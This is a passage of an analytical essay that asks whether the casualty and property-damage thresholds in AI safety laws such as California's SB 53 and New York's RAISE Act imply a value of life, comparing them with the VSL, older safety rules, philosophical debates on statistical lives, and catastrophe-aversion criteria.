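They did give a reason for defining catastrophic risk. A working group that Newsom convened after his veto recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This helps explain why the definition covers expert-level help with weapons, but not why the casualty threshold should be 50 or 100 or the damage threshold $1 billion.

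The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill again on 11 September. Its staff listed 13 ways in which amendments since July had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The lower casualty threshold didn't belong on that list, because it had widened the bill and was introduced earlier. But the staff didn't explain the choice of 50 elsewhere in their analysis. They updated the number of people in their comments but still referred to damage to "rights in money or property", words the bill no longer used. This doesn't suggest that anyone was checking the casualty and damage thresholds against each other.

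If the legislators had been working with an exchange rate, an obvious way to make the definition stricter would have been to halve both thresholds, to 50 people or $500 million. That would have kept the ratio at $10 million per person. They may have deliberately doubled the weight of a person against property, but that would be a large change in the value of life to make without announcing it.

### What counts as damage

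The legislators also changed what the $1 billion covers. The July amendments replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and defined property as tangible or intangible. By September the bill excluded losses in the value of equity. The new wording looks narrower, though lawyers could argue about some cases, such as money stolen from bank accounts. The threshold stayed at $1 billion, but an incident may now have to cause more total economic harm to reach it.

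The losses that the law leaves out affect any attempt to treat the ratio as a price. Suppose that a cyberattack costs the economy $2 billion, half in destroyed property and half in lost business that the law doesn't count. The attack only just reaches the $1 billion threshold, but dividing its total cost by 50 people gives a ratio of $40 million per person. An attack with a different share of uncounted losses would give another figure. The VSL is an amount of money that people could spend on anything, so comparing it with property damage alone mixes two kinds of dollar.

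Another change limited which harms could be added together. In July the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that this vastly expanded the bill, and by September only a single incident counted. A thousand thefts of $1.1 million each, carried out as one scheme, would have passed the damage threshold under the July wording, but probably wouldn't under the final wording unless a court treated them as one incident. This change made both thresholds harder to reach, but perhaps not equally, because a long series of thefts is easier to imagine than a long series of mass poisonings.

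The trade groups quoted both numbers in the definition and complained that it covered harms people can already cause with ordinary software. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said the definition was vague and lacked clear and objective thresholds. None of these objections was that the bill valued a person too highly or too little against property. The trade groups didn't raise the point either in the letter that the staff printed in September, after the ratio had doubled. If they had thought the two numbers set a price on casualties, they would have had good reason to dispute it.

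### Another pair in the same law

SB 53's incident-reporting rules contain a second pair of thresholds. A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but not if it only damages property. The developer generally has to report property damage alone only if a catastrophic risk has materialized, which means damage of more than $1 billion. The ratio between these thresholds is $1 billion per injured person, 50 times the ratio in the definition of catastrophic risk.

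The July draft required a report when a loss of control caused any damage to money or property, so the same division would have given a figure close to zero. Within two months, the supposed value of an injury rose from almost nothing to $1 billion. The staff described the amendments as limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, but the amendments also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category.

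People and property are probably treated so differently because of the information the state needs. An injury shows that a model out of its developer's control can hurt people, and the state would want to know that before 50 people were hurt. Requiring a report of every broken machine might give officials more reports than they could handle. These reasons justify different thresholds for different purposes without any change in what an injury is worth.

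### New York

New York's legislators also started with 100 people. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes the act's original definition of "critical harm", which covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage to money or property rights. The ratio was therefore $10 million per person, as in California's July draft.

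The original act used this definition for something stronger than disclosure. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The two thresholds would only have determined which harms a court considered, even though their ratio arguably matters more in a law that can keep a product off the market. The court would still have had to decide how large a risk was unreasonable. An economist could have helped with that decision by multiplying the VSL by the expected number of deaths, but she would not have used the $10 million.

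Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with the 100-casualty threshold still in it, after agreeing with the legislature to amend the act later. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reproduces her signing memo. She described the coming changes as "certain clarifications" and mentioned published safety frameworks, reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but not the casualty threshold.

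The amending bill, the New York State Senate's S. 8828, halved the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and left the damage threshold at $1 billion. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, groups the amendment's effects into a narrower class of large developers, lower penalties and later enforcement. None of these groups includes the change to the casualty threshold. The firm's lawyers say only, in a later comparison, that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

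From December 2025 to March 2026, New York had a law with a ratio of $10 million per person, while California's was $20 million. Nobody would infer from this that New Yorkers valued a person half as much as Californians did. New York's ratio then doubled, probably because companies wanted one definition instead of two.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI defines the gravest harm differently in two documents. It wrote one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law, including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

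This is nearly California's definition, but it leaves out serious injuries. An incident with 51 people badly hurt and nobody dead would meet California's threshold but not the company's. The omission may not matter in practice, because the company presents the pair as an example of severe harm and says that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. The omission also makes the ratio $20 million per death, the only ratio among the current AI definitions discussed here with the same unit as the VSL. Leaving out injuries is weak evidence that the company meant to put a value on life.

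The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI explained that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The words "thousands" and "hundreds" allow a wide range of ratios. If thousands means anything from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and hundreds of billions means anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the extremes are:

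$100 billion ÷ 10,000 people = $10 million per person

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 people = $1 billion per person

Reading the plurals strictly, as at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, narrows the range to between $20 million and $500 million. The dollar figure also covers more than California's, because economic damage includes lost business and other costs that property damage leaves out.

OpenAI was choosing an order of magnitude for each kind of harm. If it had wanted to express a value of life, it would probably not have left that value uncertain by a factor of 100. Severity was also only one of five conditions that a type of capability had to meet before OpenAI would track it most closely. The harm also had to be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

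Neither document uses the thresholds to calculate how much safety to buy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that gives novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons needs strong safeguards before release. If a model could help an expert create a dangerous new agent, OpenAI would stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI estimated that such an agent could kill millions of people, far more than the thousands needed for severe harm, but the rule depends on what the model can do and doesn't multiply anything by the number of victims. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept a remaining risk, but it gives no price per death there either. That framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which may cause no deaths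 or property damage.

The table puts the AI definitions side by side.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage | Cannot be calculated |
| New York, original act | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage | $10 million |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage | $10 million |
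| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
| New York, amended act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | About $10 million to $1 billion |

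### Older safety rules

Regulators set thresholds of so many people or so much money long before anyone wrote an AI law. The European Union's railway safety directive, 2016/798, is an especially useful example because it contains two such thresholds and also puts a price on casualties.

The directive tells member states to count "significant" accidents in their statistics, meaning those that kill or seriously injure at least one person, do at least €150,000 of damage, or badly disrupt traffic. An independent body must investigate "serious" accidents, which are mainly collisions and derailments that kill at least one person, seriously injure at least five, or do at least €2 million of damage. Dividing money by deaths gives €150,000 per death by the first definition and €2 million by the second, though both definitions come from the same directive and cover the same railways and passengers.

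The directive also requires member states to estimate the cost of accidents by multiplying the numbers of deaths and serious injuries by a "value of preventing a casualty", then adding the cost of material damage, environmental damage and delays. Like the VSL, this value is based partly on surveys of what people would pay for safety. Adding casualties and money together requires a price per casualty, but the drafters didn't take that price from either pair of thresholds.

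The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. A member state must notify the European Commission of an accident that kills one person, or that does at least €2 million of damage to property inside the site or €500,000 outside it. If these thresholds set a value of life, the same death would be worth €2 million when compared with damage inside the site and €500,000 when compared with damage outside it. It is more likely that the threshold is lower outside the site because damage there is a clearer sign that safety measures failed.

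Another criterion in the same annex does set an exchange rate, between people and time. An accident also qualifies if people have to evacuate or stay indoors for more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the number of hours is at least 500. Keeping 100 people indoors for five hours therefore counts the same as keeping 50 indoors for ten. The drafters multiplied these two quantities so that more of one could make up for less of the other, but they didn't combine deaths and euros this way.

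The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), comes closest to treating the human and dollar losses in a threshold as equally bad. Under the standard, engineers grade the worst plausible result of each hazard. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The engineers then combine the grade with the hazard's probability to find its risk level, which determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A hazard that could kill one person therefore gets the same risk level as an equally probable hazard that could destroy a $10 million aircraft.

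The $10 million was also close to the Department of Transportation's VSL of $9.1 million for the same year. But the standard's previous edition, published in 2000, put a single death in the top grade alongside a loss of more than $1 million. The ratio of dollars to deaths therefore rose tenfold in 12 years, much more than prices or incomes did. Even in 2012, the grade didn't depend on how many people a hazard could kill, so accidents that killed one person or 300 both counted as catastrophic.

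| Rule | People | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU railway directive, accidents counted in statistics | 1 killed or seriously injured | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| EU railway directive, accidents that require an investigation | 1 killed or 5 seriously injured | €2 million | €2 million |
| Seveso III, damage outside the site | 1 killed | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Seveso III, damage inside the site | 1 killed | €2 million | €2 million |
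| Military standard, 2000 edition | 1 killed or totally disabled | More than $1 million | $1 million |
| Military standard, 2012 edition | 1 killed or totally disabled | At least $10 million | $10 million |

The ratios in the European rules are well below any American VSL, probably because those rules determine which accidents officials should count or study. A €150,000 accident that hurts nobody may come from the same fault as a later one that kills someone, so a low financial threshold makes sense. Choosing a threshold for this purpose doesn't require believing that the damage is as bad as a death.

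### Whether the pairs still reveal something

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and still argue that the pairs aren't arbitrary. No legislature has defined an AI catastrophe as 50 casualties or $50 million of damage, or as 50 casualties or $1 trillion. The first definition would equate one casualty with $1 million of damage, and someone would surely have objected that it gave property too much weight. When people put two harms under one word such as "catastrophic", they presumably check that neither looks trivial beside the other. If so, the pairs carry some information about how bad people think each harm is, even though nobody divided the dollars by the casualties.

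SB 1047 gives this argument some direct support. After its list of specific critical harms, the bill added other grave harms "of comparable severity". Its drafters evidently considered the listed harms, including mass casualties and $500 million of damage, similarly serious. The American definitions that use the word "catastrophic" also give broadly similar ratios, from $10 million per person in the 2012 military standard to $20 million in the state AI laws.

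But fewer of the figures in the tables are independent judgments than it might seem. New York's current numbers and the $20 million in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both follow California's law. The original New York act and the July draft of SB 53 used almost the same wording, so they probably share a source too. The military standard is separate, but its earlier edition gave a ratio only a tenth as large for the same word.

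The drafting record also shows how coarse any shared sense of severity must be. California doubled its ratio in July 2025, and New York did the same the following March. The staff who wrote California's analyses gave no reason for the change, Hochul didn't mention it in her memo, and the opponents whose letters the staff printed didn't complain about it. If those people had a sense of how much property damage is as bad as 50 casualties, it wasn't precise enough for them to notice a factor of two. California's $20 million is only 1.4 times the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, so a drafter could have written SB 53 with the VSL in mind or without ever having heard of it.

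## Whether the victims of a catastrophe are statistical or identified

Even if California's legislators had carefully weighed people against property, someone could still object to comparing their ratio with the VSL, because the VSL is a price for small risks spread over many people, whereas a disaster kills particular people. Schelling drew this distinction when he introduced the idea of the VSL. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, quote him as saying that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death". A statistical death is one that officials expect from such a widely spread risk, without being able to name the victim in advance. An identified death is the death of a known person.

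### Three kinds of knowledge

The objection conflates three things officials may know: who will die, how many will die, and whether the deaths have already happened.

| Situation | Do officials know who? | Do they know how many? | Have the people died? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners trapped underground | Yes | No, because rescuers may reach them | No |
| A building project that is sure to kill one worker | No | Yes | No |
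| Next year's air pollution across a country | No, and they may never know | Roughly | No |
| A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe next year | No | No, and probably nobody will die | No |
| The month after such a catastrophe | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |

Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, suspects that people are moved more by knowing that somebody is in serious danger than by knowing the person's name. She asks whether people respond any differently to a ship lost at sea when nobody has the passenger list.

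There is also no sharp line between statistical and identified people. Hammitt and Treich treat the difference as depending on how much officials know about how risk varies from person to person. If a chemical plant might explode, its night shift is in far more danger than people across town, even though nobody can say which workers would die.

### Before the event

SB 53 is about the risk of a catastrophe, so a developer has to assess it before anything has happened, when nobody knows who the victims would be. At that stage they are as anonymous as the people a crash barrier might save.

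Suppose an accident that would kill 50 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and any of California's 39 million residents could be among the victims. The accident causes 0.5 expected deaths a year, so each resident's annual risk of dying in it is about 1.3 in 100 million. At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, each resident would pay about 18 cents a year to remove that risk, and all the residents together would pay about $7.1 million.

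The same 1% chance of losing $1 billion of property is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Dividing that loss by the 0.5 expected deaths gives $20 million per expected death, the same as California's threshold ratio, because the 1% cancels out. The ratio now has the same unit as the VSL, but it still comes from the two thresholds, not from anyone's willingness to pay.

The $7.1 million is an ordinary use of the VSL, even though the accident would kill real people. Road accidents also kill real people, and an economist who values a crash barrier knows that it will save some of them.

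The 18-cent figure is also doubtful because no researcher has asked Californians what they would pay to avoid a risk of 1.3 in 100 million. The VSL comes mainly from jobs with risks of around 1 in 10,000, nearly 8,000 times larger. The calculation assumes that people would pay the same amount per unit of risk to avoid the tiny risk, but they may not notice it at all.

### Broome's argument

John Broome, a British philosopher who began as an economist, thinks that ex ante valuation is a mistake even for small risks. His target was the economist E. J. Mishan, who had proposed valuing the risk of death instead of death itself. Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, argues roughly as follows:

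1. A project is worthwhile if the people who gain from it can fully compensate the people who lose, and actually do so. The cost to each loser is the smallest sum she would accept as full compensation.
2. No sum can compensate a person for her own immediate death if she can't leave the money to anyone. Measured in money, the cost of her death is infinite.
3. If a project is certain to kill someone, then some particular person will suffer that loss, even if nobody can name her yet.
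4. She would accept a small payment for the risk, but only because she doesn't know that she is the one who will die. Her ignorance doesn't make her loss any smaller.
5. The government knows that somebody will suffer this loss, so it should count the cost as infinite from the start.

Broome supports the third and fourth steps with examples. In one, a computer has listed the people who will die, and the list is in a sealed box. If officials open the box, the victims will refuse every offer and the project will fail the test. If they leave it shut, everyone will accept a little money for a small risk and the project will pass. In another, the government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. It knows from test results who is ill but hasn't told the patients, so it can still compensate everyone cheaply.

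He also imagines a choice between a project that will kill one known person and another that will kill a thousand unknown people. Mishan's method favours killing the thousand. At today's VSL, a thousand statistical deaths would cost $14.2 billion, while no sum would compensate the one person who knows she will die.

Broome's last example applies to the 18 cents. In it, people can't tell a risk of one in ten million from no risk, and ask for no money to accept it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count the cost as zero. The risk to each Californian in the 1% example is about an eighth of one in ten million.

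So Broome concludes that the correct valuation is ex post, made once the details of a project's effects are settled. An ex ante valuation is useful only if it comes close to the ex post one, and for deaths it never does, because the ex ante value is finite and the ex post value is infinite.

Broome thinks a project that causes a death may still be worth doing if it spares millions of people great suffering. A compensation test can show that a project should go ahead, but failing the test doesn't show that the project should be rejected. He does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable, and compares money to roses. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, nobody would infer that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Roses would just be a poor measure of its value, and he thinks money is a similarly poor measure of how bad death is.

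### When nobody may die

Broome's third step requires that the project is certain to kill someone. That is nearly true of a large dam or a year of air pollution, but not of a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. In 99 years out of 100, nobody dies and the ex post cost is zero. The government isn't taking advantage of a victim's ignorance, because there probably won't be a victim.

This only partly answers the argument. If a government accepts 100 independent risks of this kind, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster within the year is about 63%. With 500 such risks, it is over 99%. A government that approves each risk because it will probably kill nobody can still be almost sure that its decisions together will kill someone.

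Broome's first step is also a problem for anyone who defends the 18 cents as a price Californians would accept. He thinks a compensation test justifies a project only if the losers actually receive the money, and SB 53 doesn't make developers pay residents anything for the risk they bear. The $7.1 million might still be a reasonable measure of how bad the risk is, but it can't show that residents have agreed to the risk.

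### Replies to Broome

Broome's article drew several replies, including ones in 1979 by James Buchanan and Roger Faith, by Michael Jones-Lee and by Alan Williams. Jones-Lee attacked the second step. In a passage that Linnerooth quotes, he pointed out that people who care about their dependants and can leave them money don't regard money as worthless after their death. Linnerooth thinks this is correct but only a matter of degree, since most parents presumably think their children need them more than an inheritance.

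The more general defence of ex ante valuation is that people have to decide with the information they have. Someone who drives to work accepts a small risk of death in return for a better job. If she dies on the road, that doesn't show that her decision was wrong or that she should have valued the trip as if she knew she would crash. A government that chooses for many such people can reasonably use the same information as they would.

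Linnerooth quotes a version of this argument about kidney dialysis that Milton Weinstein, Donald Shepard and Joseph Pliskin made in 1975. A patient whose kidneys have failed would give everything she has for treatment. The three thought it was more relevant to ask people before they fell ill whether they wanted to pay for a dialysis service. *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* (Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin, 1980) shows that the two questions can produce different values. It concludes that there is no unique value per life saved, partly because willingness to pay depends on whether the valuation is ex ante or ex post.

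Not every economist prefers to value lives before the victims are known. Marginal Revolution's *Why they might drum me out of the Economists’ Corp* (2006), an economics blog post about a woman who died after her ventilator was switched off, favors the ex post valuation. It argues that everyone knew by then that she needed the ventilator, so it makes no sense to go back to an imaginary time when they didn't. This is a good argument when better information exists, but it doesn't count against the $7.1 million figure, because nobody knows before a catastrophe who its victims will be.

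According to Hammitt and Treich, Alistair Ulph thought in 1982 that the paradox arose from judging projects by the sum of people's welfare, which he considered the wrong standard. Hammitt and Treich keep that standard and instead blame the use of money to measure welfare.

Linnerooth also attributes such large demands to the falling value of money. The woman in the earlier example demands $4.8 billion to accept a 50% risk of death because money has become less valuable to her, not because her life has become more valuable. Linnerooth shows that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should take the rate at which people trade money for safety when they are almost sure to survive, and apply it to risks of every size. On that view, the woman's 50% risk is valued at $7.1 million, half her VSL of $14.2 million.

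That supports using the VSL in the 39-million-person example, where everyone is almost sure to survive. Linnerooth accepts ex ante valuation for small risks but rejects it for large ones. She agrees with much of Broome's criticism but keeps the VSL, which he wanted to discard.

Broome's later view is closer to this than his 1978 article might suggest. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), he holds that the badness of a risk of death is the badness of the death multiplied by its probability. So, leaving fairness aside, exposing 10,000 similar people to a 1 in 10,000 risk each is as bad as exposing one person to certain death. He now allows that what people would pay is useful information if analysts adjust it for how much money matters to each person. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he criticises EPA for leaving such adjustments out of its 2023 estimate of the harm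 from carbon emissions.

Broome also says that he hates the word "statistical", because it suggests that a million deaths are something other than a million tragedies. He denies that the death of an unknown person is less bad than the death of a known one, and he thinks money measures both badly. His view therefore doesn't support the objection that the VSL can't apply to a catastrophe because it covers only statistical deaths.

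### How information changes the total

Hammitt and Treich show that Broome's paradox doesn't depend on certain death or infinite sums. In their example, two people care only about the money they can expect to be alive to enjoy. Without a proposed project, each has $1 million and is sure to survive. The project would give each of them $120,000 but impose an average risk of death of 10%.

If neither knows who is in more danger, each needs about $111,000 as compensation for a 10% risk. The $120,000 is more than enough, so the project passes. Now suppose they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none. The first needs $250,000 and the second needs nothing, an average of $125,000, so the project fails. The expected number of deaths is still 0.2 and the average welfare of the two people is the same, so the project fails only because of what they learned.

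For safety measures, identifying the people at risk can lead to less protection. For example, two people might each have $1 million and an 80% chance of surviving. A programme that raises each person's chance to 90% is worth about $111,000 to each of them, or $222,000 in total. If they learn that all the benefit will go to one of them, raising her chance to 100%, she will pay $200,000 and the other will pay nothing. The programme prevents the same number of expected deaths, but its total value has fallen by about $22,000.

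The total can rise again if people learn that the danger itself is concentrated. Suppose 50 people will die and a programme can save 20 of them. If the 50 could be anyone among millions of people with $1 million each, the programme is worth about $20 million in total. If everyone knows exactly which 50 are doomed, each will give up everything for a 40% chance of rescue, and the total is $50 million. With more realistic assumptions about how people value extra money, Hammitt and Treich find that the total can go up or down as the group at risk shrinks.

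These results imply that a cost-benefit analysis can be manipulated. Hammitt and Treich warn that people with an interest in a project could release information about who is at risk when doing so helps them, or rush the decision before the information arrives. This is a practical version of Broome's complaint about the sealed box. An agency can avoid much of the problem by applying one VSL to every expected death, whoever faces the risk, as the Department of Transportation does.

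SB 53 avoids this problem in another way, since its casualty threshold doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay. Fifty-one deaths count the same whether the victims all live near one chemical plant or are scattered across the state.

### Concentrated and spread risks

The cases of the scattered strangers and the neighbours may still differ morally. Linnerooth gives the example of a planned power station that would put its workers at high risk and the surrounding population at low risk. The budget can pay for either cleaner chimneys or safer working conditions. Cleaner chimneys would save more years of life, but safer working conditions would spread the risk more evenly.

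Britain's National Radiological Protection Board once recommended putting a higher cost on a given total dose of radiation when a few people receive it than when many share it. It reasoned that the compensation people need for a risk rises faster than the risk itself. Broome agrees that spreading a risk is fairer, but thinks the board's reason is a bad one. Someone near death asks for more compensation because money is of less use to her, which has nothing to do with fairness. He would first measure how much good a policy does, then consider fairness separately.

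In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that not knowing who will die can make a moral difference. He starts from contractualism, the view that a policy must be justifiable to each affected person individually. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

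If the government uses the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. Frick thinks using it is still permissible because it gives every child the better prospect, and officials could explain the choice to any parent this way. If officials knew in advance which 1,000 children the vaccine would not protect, they could not give those children's parents this explanation, because those children would be better off with a paralysed leg.

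Broome's sealed box is a hard case for this view. If the names of the 1,000 children are in the box, it seems wrong that officials can make the second vaccine acceptable by leaving it shut. But if, as Broome holds, the deaths of 1,000 unknown children count exactly as much as those of 1,000 known children, it is hard to explain why parents could sensibly choose the second vaccine for their own child yet the government could not choose it for all children.

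The disagreement continues in *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, whose contributors differ over whether a person in great danger has a stronger claim to help than many people in slight danger. Economists are similarly divided. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares the VSL with methods that add up people's welfare instead of money, some of which give extra weight to the worse off. Economists can apply those methods either to each person's prospects beforehand or to the possible outcomes.

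Frick's reasoning would support evaluating a risk ex ante when it is spread over 39 million people, at least if all of them stood to gain from the technology. It would give much less support to doing so when the risk fell on the neighbours of one site and the benefits went elsewhere.

### Whether people give more to identified victims

Many psychologists believe that people care more about an identified victim than about statistical ones, though the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. If they are right, the VSL might understate how strongly the public would react to a catastrophe once the victims were identified.

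In the best-known experiment, *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid about 120 people $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics. When the researchers told people about this bias beforehand, donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed.

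Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was clearest when a photograph showed a single child in poverty who wasn't to blame for her situation.

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman then repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023). They found no difference between what participants said they would donate to the identified girl and to the statistical victims. Because the donations were hypothetical, the study doesn't rule out an effect when real money is at stake. But it had about eight times as many participants as the original, and the researchers found signs that journals had favoured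 positive results.

Even a large effect would have limited relevance to the VSL, because these experiments measure what people give to help a stranger, whereas the VSL measures what they would pay for their own safety. Hammitt and Treich find that ordinary concern for other people gives no reason to favour identified lives in a cost-benefit analysis. Someone who cares about another person's welfare also cares about what that person has to pay for safety, so her concern adds to the costs as well as the benefits.

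They think politics and law are more likely explanations for the special treatment of known victims. A mining company's director who refuses to pay to rescue a trapped miner may face criminal charges, even if she has spent heavily on preventing accidents. When the victim is known, people can also trace the death to a particular decision and blame whoever made it.

### Money paid after deaths

Once people have died, courts generally consider what their families have lost. *Dollars and Death* (2005), by Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, compares this with regulation, where American agencies usually apply one VSL to everyone. In wrongful-death suits, courts in most states leave out the victim's own loss of life and concentrate on lost income and support for dependants, so a high earner's death costs the defendant more than a child's. Schelling objected to valuing safety by future earnings, but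 courts still use earnings because they are trying to replace money the family would have received.

Posner and Sunstein think courts and regulators should learn from each other. Courts should compensate for the value of life to the person who lost it, and regulators should pay more attention to what dependants lose. If courts followed that advice, damages would move closer to the VSL.

The fund that Congress set up for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 worked much like a wrongful-death suit. Its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, estimated each victim's lost earnings. He added $250,000 for the victim's suffering and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant, then subtracted life insurance and similar payments. The families of 2,880 people who died received an average of about $2.1 million, with awards from $250,000 to $7.1 million. EPA's VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars was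 more than three times that average.

At that average, 51 deaths would come to about $106 million, against $724 million at the current VSL. Both figures can be right because they serve different purposes. An official deciding in 2000 whether airlines should fit stronger cockpit doors would have needed to know what passengers would pay for a slightly safer flight, while Feinberg needed to know what each victim had earned and whom they had supported.

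## Whether many deaths at once count for more

Multiplying the VSL by the 51 deaths needed to cross California's casualty threshold treats 51 deaths in one incident as equal to 51 deaths in separate accidents. Many people suspect that a single disaster is worse, and some safety regulators have written that view into their rules. If they are right, $14.2 million per death is too low for the incidents SB 53 covers, and a higher figure would close some or all of the gap with the $20 million ratio.

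The VSL can't settle whether many deaths at once count for more, because a person thinking only of her own survival has no reason to care how many strangers would die with her. Analysts add the assumption that 51 deaths are 51 times as bad as one when they multiply the VSL by the number of deaths.

### A formula for catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion means treating many deaths in one event as worse than the same number of separate deaths. A simple formula for it is:

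harm = N^a

Here an event that kills N people has a harm of Nᵃ, where a determines how quickly harm grows with N. A single death always counts as 1. If a = 1, 50 deaths in one event count the same as 50 separate deaths. If a = 2, they count as 50² = 2,500, so one accident that kills 50 people is as bad as 2,500 accidents that kill one person each. If a is below 1, 50 deaths at once count for less than 50 separate deaths.

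*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of the evidence, defines catastrophe aversion more generally. It compares risks that have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how widely the possible death tolls are spread. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the wider spread is catastrophe accepting, and someone who has no preference is catastrophe neutral. Standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral because it multiplies the VSL by expected deaths and ignores the spread.

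An example from Cass Sunstein illustrates the difference. One environmental problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people. Another has a 50% chance of killing 400 people, and a third is certain to kill 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so at today's VSL, eliminating any one of them is worth $2.84 billion. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because he thinks losing most of a country's population is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. With a = 2, the first problem would be a million times as bad as the third, even after accounting for its low probability.

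### What regulators have done

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began to argue that society fears large accidents more than its everyday hazards would suggest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. The engineers inferred this attitude from the hazards society already seemed to tolerate.

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set its own limit in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The number of people is the same as California's, but HSE paired it with a frequency instead of a sum of money. When HSE later estimated the risks around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded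 the limit.

An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth about $142,000 a year at the American VSL. Regulators who set limits on the risk of such accidents first discard any option that leaves the risk above the limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the remaining options.

HSE's limit is a single point, but a regulator can also draw a line that sets a maximum frequency for every death toll:

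maximum frequency = C ÷ N^s

The frequency is for accidents that kill N or more people, C sets how strict the line is overall, and s is its slope when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. With s = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line. Rheinberger and Treich regard a slope above 1 as catastrophe averse.

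The traditional Dutch guideline for people living near hazardous installations has a slope of 2, so the permitted frequency falls with the square of the death toll. The table compares this guideline with a line of slope 1 through HSE's point.

| Deaths in one accident | Slope of 1, through HSE's point | Dutch guideline, slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
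| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch guideline is 500 times as strict as HSE's limit. Only part of that gap comes from the Dutch line's steeper slope, since the guideline is already 100 times as strict at ten deaths. HSE's limit marks the risk it considers intolerable, whereas Dutch officials could approve a project above the guideline if they justified the decision.

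### Why such lines give odd results

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two made-up examples, both using the line with a slope of 1, show how.

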